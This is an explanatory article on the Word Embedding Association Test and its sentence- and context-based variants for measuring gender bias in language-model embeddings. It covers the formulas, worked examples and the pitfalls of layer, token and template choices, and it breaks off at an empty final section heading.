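# Word-embedding association tests on large language models: measuring gender bias and unequal representation

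## How the Word Embedding Association Test works

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for stereotypes in how computer programs represent words. Programs that process language, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, turn each word into a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The test takes two sets of words, such as science terms and arts terms, and measures whether one set is closer than the other to words for men relative to words for women. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the test and showed that numbers computed from ordinary web text reproduce associations psychologists had already documented in people, such as that of men with careers and women with family.

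Caliskan and colleagues designed the test for older language technology, but it is still widely used. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, list applications to clinical notes, legal opinions and two centuries of historical text, and adaptations to systems that process images, speech and video. In September 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* applied the original formula to job advertisements, using two recent models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding.

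### Words as vectors

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word, a sentence or a passage. A single number in the list usually means nothing to a human reader, so the useful information comes from comparing vectors. According to *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023), one way to build word embeddings is to train a neural network on a large body of text to predict which words occur together, and to keep the vectors that make the predictions accurate. Words that appear near similar words then end up with similar vectors. If "she" appears near "cooking" more often than "he" does, the vectors will tend to reflect that.

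Caliskan and colleagues worked mainly with GloVe, a method that computes vectors from counts of how often words occur within ten words of each other. They downloaded vectors that GloVe's developers had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text (a token is roughly a word). The set has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million different tokens. Because the vectors already existed, the researchers could not tune them towards the result they expected, and any stereotype they found was present in a tool that others were using.

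GloVe and the closely related word2vec produce static embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. A word with several meanings therefore gets only one vector. For example, a static embedding merges "Will" the man's name with "will" the auxiliary verb. When Caliskan and colleagues tested names commonly used for both sexes, they had to discard the 20% whose vectors least resembled those of other names.

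Newer language models compute contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 pass a sentence through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller versions, and each layer revises every word's vector based on other words in the sentence. "Nurse" therefore has different vectors in a sentence about a hospital ward and one about nursing a grudge. Running the test on such a model requires choosing which sentences to use and which layer to read, and the versions of the test for sentences and contexts differ largely in how they make those choices. An embedding model, such as the two applied to job advertisements, is built to turn a text of any length into one vector for search, clustering or classification.

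To say how close two vectors are, the test uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For two vectors u and v with n numbers each:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and multiplying their matching entries and adding gives 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine depends only on direction because the formula divides by the lengths, so replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) still gives 0.96.

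A cosine of 0.3 between "science" and "man" has no obvious meaning on its own. Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their test uses only differences between average cosines. Those differences can still mislead when a model's vectors cluster in a few directions, and Ono and colleagues propose a correction for this distortion.

### From response times to angles

The design comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychology test that Anthony Greenwald and two co-authors introduced in 1998. In the IAT, a person sorts words on a screen by pressing a left or a right key. In a version about gender and careers, male names and career words might share the left key while female names and family words share the right. Later in the session the names change sides, so that female names share a key with career words. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald,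 Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard procedure with seven blocks of trials, four of them with shared keys, and a score that depends mainly on the difference in response time between the two pairings. If a person sorts faster when male names share a key with career words, psychologists interpret this as a sign that the person associates careers more readily with men than with women.

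Researchers disagree about what the human test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), measures. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, finds no evidence that it captures implicit attitudes, while Greenwald and colleagues defend it as a noisy measure of stable associations. Researchers from both camps collaborated on *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), a study of 2,114 White Americans. Self-reports explained about 45% of the variance in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures explained about 2.5% beyond that. When a word embedding reproduces an IAT result, the match shows that the same association appears in text and in sorting speed, but not how closely either is related to behaviour.

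Caliskan and colleagues replaced response time with cosine similarity. They expect a small angle between the vectors of words that a person would pair quickly. They took all their word lists from earlier psychological studies, which removed one opportunity to pick words that favour the hypothesis. They compared whole sets of words because most words have several meanings, which makes comparisons between two single words noisy.

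Caliskan and colleagues first checked the test on a harmless association. Greenwald's original study had found that people pair flowers with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones, more easily than the reverse, with an effect size of 1.35 among 32 participants. GloVe gave an effect size of 1.50 for the same words. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures. A human study computes its effect size from variation among people and among trials, which a table of word vectors doesn't contain because the "subjects" of the new test "are words, not people".

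### The formulas

The test needs four sets of words: two target sets, X and Y, which must be the same size, and two attribute sets, A and B. In the maths test, X contains maths words, Y arts words, A male terms and B female terms. The letter w stands for any single target word, and cos for the cosine similarity defined above.

The calculation starts with an association score for each target word:

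s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

A positive score means that w is closer, on average, to the words in A. If "algebra" has a mean cosine of 0.25 with the male terms and 0.20 with the female terms, its score is 0.05.

The test statistic adds up these scores over each target set and takes the difference:

s(X, Y, A, B) = (sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X) − (sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y)

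The effect size d uses means in place of sums and divides by the spread of the scores:

d = [(mean of s(x, A, B) over X) − (mean of s(y, A, B) over Y)] / (standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y together)

Dividing by the standard deviation puts d on a scale with the same end points in every model, which the association scores themselves don't have. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, show that the largest association score a word can reach depends on how far apart the two attribute sets lie in the model. If â is the average of the vectors in A after scaling each to length 1, and b̂ is the same for B, no score can exceed the length of â − b̂. A score of 0.05 may therefore be large in one model and small in another. Across ten models, they found lengths from 0.198 for a small version of RoBERTa to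 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet figure cannot come from vectors of length 1, whose averages are never more than 2 apart, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

The p-value comes from a permutation test. Pool all the target words and divide them again into two sets of equal size, Xᵢ and Yᵢ, in every possible way. Compute the test statistic for each division. Then:

p = share of divisions for which s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)

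If the labels "maths" and "arts" had no bearing on the scores, the real division would look like any other. A small p means that few divisions separate the scores as strongly as the real one. The test is one-sided because it counts only divisions that favour the expected direction.

The 2017 paper leaves some details unclear for anyone programming the test. Caliskan and colleagues write that the test permutes the attribute words, but their formula divides up the target words, and Ono and colleagues and Schröder and colleagues both restate the formula's version. The paper also does not specify whether to use the population standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by the number of words, or the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less. The strict ">" excludes the real division of the target words from the count, so p can be exactly zero. These details hardly matter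 with long word lists, but the lists in this field are often short.

### A worked example

In an invented example, each target set has only two words. The two maths words have association scores of 0.06 and 0.04, and the two arts words have scores of −0.02 and 0.00.

The maths words average 0.05 and the arts words −0.01, a difference of 0.06. The four scores together average 0.02 and deviate from that average by 0.04, 0.02, −0.04 and −0.02. The squared deviations add up to 0.004. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a population standard deviation of 0.0316, so d = 0.06/0.0316 = 1.90. Dividing by three instead gives a sample standard deviation of 0.0365, so d = 1.64. Because the two effect sizes differ by about 0.25, studies should state which standard deviation they use.

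The table changes the scores in three ways, with the population standard deviation throughout.

| Case | Maths words | Arts words | Difference of means | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.06, 0.04 | −0.02, 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.0316 | 1.90 |
| Every score divided by ten | 0.006, 0.004 | −0.002, 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.00316 | 1.90 |
| 0.05 added to every score | 0.11, 0.09 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0316 | 1.90 |
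| Same means, wider spread | 0.10, 0.00 | 0.04, −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.0583 | 1.03 |

Dividing every association score by ten also divides the difference in means and the standard deviation by ten, so the effect size d does not change. A large d can therefore come from tiny differences in cosine similarity. Reporting the association scores alongside d lets readers see whether the differences are small.

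Adding 0.05 to every score also leaves d unchanged, although all four words now lie closer to the male terms. The effect size only compares maths words with arts words, so a positive value does not establish that the arts words lean towards women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* compares 20 "agentic" job postings, written in the language of drive and independence, with 20 "communal" ones, written in the language of care and cooperation, and finds effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The formula supports only the conclusion that communal postings lean less towards the male terms than agentic ones do, but the paper infers that, "by construction", the communal postings lie closer to the female terms than to the male ones. Establishing that would require checking the sign of each posting's own score.

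In the last row, both means stay the same but the scores are more spread out, and d falls to 1.03. Schröder and colleagues prove that, with the population standard deviation, d always lies between −2 and 2 and reaches an end point only when all the words within each target set have the same score. Less variation within the sets means a higher d, even if the gap between the means stays the same. In an experiment with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, they compared two selections of job titles. Stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs were more cleanly separated in the smaller selection, yet its effect size was lower. They conclude that the test is suited to confirming that a bias exists but not to measuring its size.

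A d of zero does not show that a model is unbiased either. If one maths word scores 0.06 and the other 0.00, and the arts words do the same, d is exactly zero even though two of the four words lean towards men. The test detects only one pattern, in which X is associated with A and Y with B, and misses associations that don't follow the division between the two target sets.

The p-value in the example is less impressive than the effect size. Four words can be divided into two pairs in only six ways, with test statistics of 0.12 (the real division), 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 and −0.12. No division has a higher statistic than the real one, so the strict formula gives p = 0, a certainty that four words cannot justify. Counting the real division, as careful practice does, gives 1/6, or about 0.17, the lowest p-value possible with four words. Kurita and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized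 Word Representations* that a large effect size does not guarantee a significant result, because the p-value comes from permutations.

With eight words per set, there are 12,870 possible divisions, and the smallest possible p-value drops to about 0.00008. With 20 per set, there are more than 100 billion divisions, so researchers draw a random sample of them. The study of job postings drew 2,000, so it could not distinguish p-values much below 0.0005. It also used a two-sided test, which counts extreme divisions in either direction and would give a p-value of 2/6 in the four-word example.

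Permutations also help in judging effect sizes. Across all possible divisions of n target words, d averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2/√(n − 1), again with the population version. For sixteen words, the standard deviation is 0.52. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and papers on word embeddings often borrow these labels. But with eight words per set, a "medium" effect is hard to tell from chance, because roughly one random division in six yields a d of 0.5 or more in the expected direction.

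### The three original gender tests

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten association tests, of which three concern gender. All three have eight words in every set.

The test on careers and family uses first names as its targets. The male names are Bill, Greg, Jeff, John, Kevin, Mike, Paul and Steve, and the female names are Amy, Ann, Diana, Donna, Joan, Kate, Lisa and Sarah. The two attribute sets are words about working life, such as "salary", "office" and "executive", and words about family life, such as "wedding", "parents" and "home".

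The maths and arts test reverses this arrangement by using the gendered words as attributes. Its targets are maths words such as "algebra", "calculus" and "equations", and arts words such as "poetry", "dance" and "sculpture". The male terms are "male", "man", "boy", "brother", "son", "he", "him" and "his", and the female terms are their counterparts.

The test on science and arts reuses most of those words. Science words such as "physics", "chemistry" and "NASA" replace the maths words, and "Shakespeare" replaces "sculpture". "Father", "uncle" and "grandfather" replace "male", "man" and "boy", and the female words change correspondingly.

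| Target sets | Attribute sets | People in the IAT | d in the IAT | d in GloVe (p) | d in word2vec (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family | about 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 (0.001) | 1.89 (0.0001) |
| Maths and arts | Male and female terms | about 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 (0.018) | 0.97 (0.027) |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 (0.01) | 1.24 (0.01) |

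The p-values are rounded up. The word2vec column shows the same tests on vectors that Google had trained with a different method on a different kind of text, about 100 billion tokens of news. The three effects are almost unchanged there, which is the best evidence in the paper that they are not specific to GloVe.

The result for names and careers is the strongest of the three. With sixteen target words, the maximum d is 2 under the population formula and 1.94 under the sample formula, so 1.81 and 1.89 are close to the maximum. The scale is also compressed near the top, because d divides the gap between the two sets by the standard deviation of all the scores together, which grows with the gap. Psychologists usually divide by the typical spread within a set instead. By that measure, a d of 1.81 corresponds to a gap of about 4.3 standard deviations, and a d of 1.06 to about 1.25. (The conversion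 is d/√(1 − d²/4), which assumes the population formula.) The male and female names form two well-separated groups, while the maths and arts words overlap.

A higher d in the career test still doesn't mean that GloVe associates men with careers more strongly than with maths. The denominator of d reflects how much the sixteen target words differ from one another, and these are first names in the career test but school and arts subjects in the maths test. First names are much more similar in use than "numbers" and "calculus" are, and a more uniform set of targets raises d even if the stereotype is no stronger.

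The maths and science tests also overlap too much to count as two independent findings. They share seven of their eight arts words and five of the eight terms for each gender, so an oddity in the vector for "poetry" or "hers" would affect both. The science list contains "Einstein" and the arts list "Shakespeare", both surnames of famous men, which may be close to "he" and "his" for that reason. The human study behind the science test used slightly different categories, combining maths with science and arts with language, according to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a first draft of the 2017 paper. With p-values between 0.01 and 0.03 on such short lists, the two tests together are reasonable evidence that these embeddings associate men with technical subjects, but much weaker evidence about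 the size of the association.

### From an association to a harm

Researchers who study bias in language technology distinguish two broad kinds of harm. Representational harm means portraying a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or leaving it out. Allocational harm means giving a group less of a resource or an opportunity, such as jobs, loans or medical care. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces the distinction to work by Solon Barocas and others in 2017. Its example is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women, which can affect people's beliefs about who doctors are even though nobody loses a job through it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on bias, groups the 2017 paper by Caliskan and colleagues with work on stereotyping and lists the few studies of allocational harm separately.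 A system that works less well for one group is harder to classify. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a representational harm, whereas *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) lists it separately under "capability fairness", meaning that performance should be equal across groups or differ only for a justifiable reason.

Measures of bias are likewise either intrinsic, examining a model's internal vectors as WEAT does, or extrinsic, examining the model's behaviour in a task. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) describes the extrinsic approach as comparing performance on words that relate to two different groups, for instance when a program classifies texts or works out which person a pronoun refers to. An intrinsic measure takes few resources and can be used without choosing a particular application. Because it isn't tied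 to an application, it cannot show by itself that anyone is worse off.

A WEAT score is evidence of an association between sets of words in a particular model. Calling that association harmful requires a further argument. Gallegos and colleagues complain that much of the literature lacks one, because researchers often fail to say why the behaviour is harmful and who it harms. Part of the argument is about which words should be neutral. Schröder and colleagues point out that "aunt" and "uncle" are gendered by definition, while "nurse" should not be. Removing all gender from a model's vectors therefore makes little sense as a general aim, since a program that confused aunts with uncles would perform worse.

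Caliskan and colleagues also devised a variant of the test that scores single words, and applied it to the names of 50 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted its mean cosine with male terms from its mean cosine with female terms, then divided by the standard deviation of all those cosines. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the United States in 2015. This suggests that the vector for "nurse" leans towards women largely because most nurses are women. Someone who wants to describe a society through its texts can treat that as a success of the method, but the same association is a fault in a system that ranks applicants for a nursing post, because the share of women in a profession does not show whether a particular man would be good at it.

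Caliskan and colleagues also found stereotyped behaviour in a working product. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time rendered two Turkish sentences with that pronoun as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". But they computed their effect sizes from GloVe and word2vec and did not examine the vectors inside the translation system, so they found the associations and the stereotyped output in different models. Linking vector associations to behaviour would take a study that measures both in the same model and finds that they rise and fall together.

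## Getting a word's vector out of a language model

GloVe and word2vec store one vector for each word, so a tester can look up the vector for "nurse". A large language model produces many vectors for the same word, and the tester's choice among them can reverse the result. On versions of BERT alone, the test on careers and family has produced effect sizes from −0.74 to 1.05.

A model first splits text into tokens. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. The model then looks up a vector for each token in its input embedding table, the one component that resembles GloVe. The later layers transform these vectors into new ones called hidden states. In an encoder such as BERT, the vector at each position can draw on the whole sentence. Chat models such as Llama and Qwen are decoder-only models, which produce text from left to right, so the vector at each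 position depends only on that token and the ones before it. These models use the last layer's vector to predict the next token.

### Which layer to read

The input embedding table holds one fixed vector per token, so the original formulas apply unchanged and the words don't have to be placed in sentences. But a word that the model splits into several tokens has no entry of its own, and the entries mostly identify a token rather than describe its meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one property from a vector, and recovered the input token's identity very accurately in the earliest layers. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of eight chat models with the models' own word associations, and left out the input table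 because it mostly encodes token identity.

Gender in particular may be hard to find in the input table. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used probes to predict whether the name at the end of a message was a woman's or a man's. Their accuracy was about 50%, or chance, on the input vectors, 72% at layer 5, and between 61% and 68% at most other layers. The probes read an average over many tokens, so the table entry for a single name could still contain some information about gender. Even so, a test on the input table examines the model before any processing, which is rarely what the tester wants to study.

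Most older studies took the word's vector from the final layer. That layer is a questionable choice in a decoder-only model, because its vector at "Amy" is used to predict what comes after "Amy". *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared every layer of models including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

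Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, reached a similar result for single words. They tried to predict 58 properties of words from the vectors of ten models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Psychologists have data on all of these properties, which include how concrete a word is, how pleasant it sounds and how early people learn it. To correct for chance, they subtracted the method's score on shuffled data. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model, and in the five decoder-only models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. Word frequency was easiest to predict from early layers, and emotional and social meaning from later ones. Gender association was not among the categories, but it resembles social meaning more than frequency, which suggests using middle layers rather than early ones.

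No single layer is right for every model, however. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) looked for the internal connections that contribute most to biased output. It found them in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 small, mainly in layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of GPT-2 large, and in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 of Llama-2. The Llama-2 result fits poorly with a preference for middle layers, but it concerns where the model produces bias, and a layer can carry an association that arose in a different layer.

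A sensible response is to report results from several layers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reads each model at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth and uses the middle layer for its main results. The tester should choose the main layer before seeing any scores, because a 32-layer model gives 32 effect sizes, and picking the largest would make almost any model look biased.

### Dedicated embedding models

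An embedding model returns one vector per text, so researchers do not have to choose a layer. Its vectors are also meant to be compared by cosine similarity, unlike a chat model's hidden states. An embedding model is the obvious choice when the system being tested is a search or ranking tool. It is a poor substitute for a chat model, even one from the same company, because the two are trained differently and may have different associations.

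Developers build these models for sentences and longer passages, so they suit whole job postings, as in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, better than the single words of the original test. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, measured how well cosines between single-word vectors agree with human similarity ratings in seven embedding models. On a benchmark of 999 word pairs, the correlation for Voyage AI's voyage-3 was −0.07 with bare words and 0.59 with the prefix "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word. The correlation for Qwen3-Embedding-8B rose from 0.29 to 0.57. An association test on bare words in voyage-3 would still have produced effect sizes, and the tester could not have told from them that the cosines were almost uncorrelated with human similarity ratings.

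The same prefix does not help every model. On a second benchmark, it raised the correlation of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large from 0.72 to 0.81 but lowered that of Cohere's model from 0.72 to 0.65. Adding just a space before the word cut the OpenAI model's correlation on that benchmark to 0.55, because some tokenizers treat a word with a leading space as a different token. Ranjan picked the best of eight formats on the same data he used to report the gains, so they are probably somewhat too high. He also measured general similarity, not gender associations. For an association test, the practical lesson is to use one prefix for all four word sets and to check on a general benchmark that it gives meaningful vectors.

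### Words in several pieces

Tokenizers split words in ways that have little to do with meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of Llama-2, which splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Converting all names to lower case may therefore change their vectors considerably.

In a decoder-only model, the first fragment is the worst choice because its vector cannot contain any information about the fragments that follow. The last fragment's vector can contain information about all the others. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does by inserting the hidden state at the last token of a split word into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, no layer's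 vector produced the whole word.

They also split ordinary one-token words into multiple tokens. By layer 15, the last token's vector matched the original word in more than 80% of cases. The match rate fell in later layers, possibly because those layers shift to predicting the next token. These results support using the last token's vector from the early and middle layers, but not for every word.

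The alternative is to average over all the word's tokens, as both Schiekiera and colleagues and Tikhomirova and Wulff do. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes on Llama-based models could identify a drug's group almost perfectly from the sum of the group's token vectors, but much less well from any single token. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found a similar advantage in averaging over the text a model generates. Both results concern stretches of text longer than one word, so they support averaging over a word's tokens only indirectly.

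The choice between the first token, the last token and the average may hardly matter for the usual word lists. Husse and Spitz compared all three and found no effect on which biases they detected, perhaps because most of the words on those lists are common enough to be a single token. The choice could matter more for rare first names. If the female names on a list are split into several tokens more often than the male ones, part of the difference between the two sets may come from tokenization, so a tester should count the tokens in each set before comparing them.

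### Words in template sentences

The simplest input is the word alone, but this gives a decoder-only model no earlier text to use. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared a word's vector in isolation with its vector in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" and with its average vector over 50 sentences from a large web corpus. Context improved the predictions for all 58 properties, and the average over sentences did better than the question. They chose 50 sentences because using more had brought little improvement in pilot runs.

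*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to put the original word lists into sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word into several templates with as little meaning as possible, producing sentences such as "This is Katie." and "Adam is there." The model turns each sentence into one vector. This is the vector at a special opening marker for BERT, the vector at the last token for GPT, and the average of all token vectors for ELMo, an older model. SEAT then applies the WEAT formulas to these sentence vectors instead of word vectors.

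On careers and family, SEAT gave an effect size of 1.74 with averaged GloVe vectors. The effect sizes with GPT (0.35), BERT (0.08) and ELMo (−0.38) were not significant. May and colleagues warned against concluding that the newer models were less biased, because the test can detect bias but cannot show that there is none.

May and colleagues' own results supported the warning. The maths and science tests share most of their words, so they should give similar p-values. With BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. With GPT, they were 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues suggested that the templates might not be as neutral as they look, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for these models.

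The harmless test on flowers and insects supports the same conclusion. On single words, ELMo, GPT and BERT all failed to associate flowers with pleasantness, with effect sizes of −0.03, 0.20 and 0.22. The models likely contained some trace of such a common association, so the vectors were probably unsuitable for the test. Anyone working with a new model can run the flower test first and distrust a gender result from vectors that fail it.

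When the words were placed in sentences, the flower test was significant for all three models, with effect sizes from 0.42 to 0.81. Part of that improvement may be an artefact of the permutation test, which counts every sentence as a separate item, so eight names in five templates become forty items. But "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." are not independent evidence about Katie, so counting them separately makes the p-value too small.

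*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) kept the templates but used the word's own vector instead of the sentence's. A sentence vector mixes the name with "this" and "is", which can hide an association. On the science test, the effect size for the smaller version of BERT rose from 0.11 with the sentence vector to 1.02 with the word's own vector. On the careers and family test, it rose from −0.74 to 0.67.

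However, the word's own vector did not always reveal more bias. Across all of Tan and Celis's tests, including those on race, 93 combinations of test and model gave a significant result with at least one of the two vectors. Of these, 34 were significant only with the word's vector, 24 only with the sentence's and 35 with both. They recommend using both vectors, which increases the chance of finding a bias but also doubles the number of tests and so the number of false alarms.

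In decoder-only models, text after a word cannot affect the word's vector. The vector at "Katie" in "Katie is here." is therefore the same as it would be for the name alone. A template provides context only if it puts text before the word, as "This is Katie." does. The same applies to real sentences, so a tester should discard those that begin with the word.

### CEAT: sampling real sentences

Any template is an arbitrary choice, and another might give a different score. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, therefore replaced templates with a large sample of real sentences. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) works as follows:

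1. For each word in the test, collect sentences that contain it. Guo and Caliskan used Reddit comments from 2014.
2. Run each sentence through the model and save the word's own vector from the top layer, using the last token if the model splits the word. (For ELMo, they added up the layers instead.)
3. Pick one saved vector at random for every word in the four sets, and compute the effect size d in the usual way.
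4. Repeat the third step N times, with N = 10,000 in the main results. This gives N effect sizes, d₁ to d_N.
5. Combine them into a weighted average, the combined effect size (CES).

The last step borrows a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the statistical method for pooling separate studies. Such a model assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, or here from one set of contexts to the next:

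CES = (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v_N d_N) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N), with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the variance within sample i, and σ² is the variance between samples. To estimate σ², let Wᵢ = 1/Vᵢ and compute

Q = ΣWᵢdᵢ² − (ΣWᵢdᵢ)² / ΣWᵢ  and  c = ΣWᵢ − ΣWᵢ² / ΣWᵢ

Then σ² = (Q − (N − 1)) / c, or zero if that is negative. The standard error of the CES is the square root of 1/Σvᵢ. Dividing the CES by its standard error gives a z-score, and the two-sided p-value comes from the standard normal distribution.

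For Vᵢ, Guo and Caliskan use the squared standard deviation of the association scores, not the sampling variance of an effect size. By the usual formula, that sampling variance is at least 0.25 for two groups of eight. The variance of the association scores is normally far smaller because each score is a difference between cosines. The term σ² then dominates the weights, all the samples count about equally, and the CES should be close to a plain average of the N effect sizes.

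The table shows the combined effect sizes for the three gender tests. The first figure comes from sentences drawn separately for each model, and the figure in brackets comes from one fixed set of sentences used for all models.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and family | 1.27 (1.31) | 0.92 (0.41) | 0.19 (0.11) | 0.36 (0.34) |
| Maths and arts | 0.64 (0.71) | 0.41 (0.20) | 0.24 (0.23) | −0.01 (−0.14) |
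| Science and arts | 0.33 (0.51) | −0.07 (0.17) | 0.26 (0.35) | −0.16 (−0.05) |

With separate sentences, nine of the twelve results were significant in the stereotyped direction. BERT's score for careers fell by more than half and its score for science changed sign, though Guo and Caliskan describe the differences between the two ways of sampling as small. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) ran CEAT on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and found gender bias only in the careers test, with a combined effect size of about 0.5.

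The p-values provide very little information. Eleven of the twelve results with separate sentences have p below 10⁻³⁰, including BERT's −0.07. If the 10,000 effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005, so even a CES of 0.06 lies twelve standard errors from zero. A tester can make the p-value as small as desired by drawing more samples. All the samples reuse the same words, so the p-value is evidence about whether other sentences would give a similar average, not about whether other maths words or female names would.

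CEAT also tends to give low scores to models whose vectors vary a lot with context. In each sample, every word's vector comes from a different random sentence, which adds noise to the word's association score. The noise widens the spread of the scores, which is the denominator of d, so d falls even if the gap between the two sets is unchanged. Guo and Caliskan conclude that bias decreases as models become more sensitive to context, from ELMo through BERT and GPT to GPT-2. The noise would produce the same ranking even if the models were equally biased.

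Averaging each word's vectors over its sentences before computing a single d removes much of this noise, but it loses the distribution of scores, which is CEAT's main advantage. A tester can recover some of that distribution by repeating the calculation with several separate batches of 50 sentences.

Both approaches measure the sampled text along with the model. If most comments that mention a nurse also contain "she", the vector for "nurse" will partly reflect the use of "she" in those comments. Husse and Spitz point out that Reddit's users are mostly young, male and American. One remedy is to put the compared words into otherwise identical sentences. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* builds 340 pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, such as "man" or "woman", across 44 professions, 20 traits and 20 activities.

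### When cosines and probabilities disagree

Kurita and colleagues took a different route in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, which also dates from 2019. BERT's training consists largely of filling in blanks, so they measured bias from the probabilities it assigns to the missing word. For the word "programmer", the calculation has three steps:

1. Give BERT the sentence "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in the blank.
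2. Blank out "programmer" as well, and record the probability of "he" again. This shows how much BERT favours "he" in such a sentence regardless of the profession.
3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.

Repeating the calculation for "she" and subtracting the result from the one for "he" gives the log-probability bias score. Suppose "programmer" raises BERT's probability for "he" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers its probability for "she" from 0.2 to 0.1. The score is ln(1.5) − ln(0.5), or about 1.10, which means the word triples the probability of "he" relative to "she".

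Kurita and colleagues compared this score with an ordinary WEAT on BERT's final layer. They computed an effect size for each and tested it for significance at the 0.01 level.

| Test | Cosine similarity | Log-probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Careers and family | 0.50, not significant | 1.13, significant |
| Maths and arts | 0.68, not significant | 0.85, significant |
| Science and arts | 0.88, not significant | 0.96, significant |

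The table does not quite establish that BERT is biased and that cosine similarity misses the bias. A cosine effect of 0.88 is marked as not significant while a probability effect of 0.85 is marked as significant, so the two columns cannot be based on equivalent significance tests. With eight words in each set, either effect would normally have a p-value near 0.05. The tests also used different words. The cosine test on careers used first names, excluding those missing from BERT's vocabulary, whereas the probability test used "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women".

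The two methods also measure different things. WEAT compares the hidden states of two words, whereas BERT fills a blank by comparing the hidden state at the blank with a stored vector for each candidate word. A gender association can therefore affect BERT's predictions without bringing the hidden states of "programmer" and "he" closer together. In that sense the probability score is closer to a measure of behaviour, and the two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

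Kurita and colleagues left open whether WEAT was unsuitable for BERT or they needed a better way to construct the vectors. The later findings about final layers make the second explanation more plausible than it was in 2019. Kurita and colleagues' own method is hard to apply to today's chat models, which predict the next word rather than fill in blanks mid-sentence.

### Errors in the code and a replication

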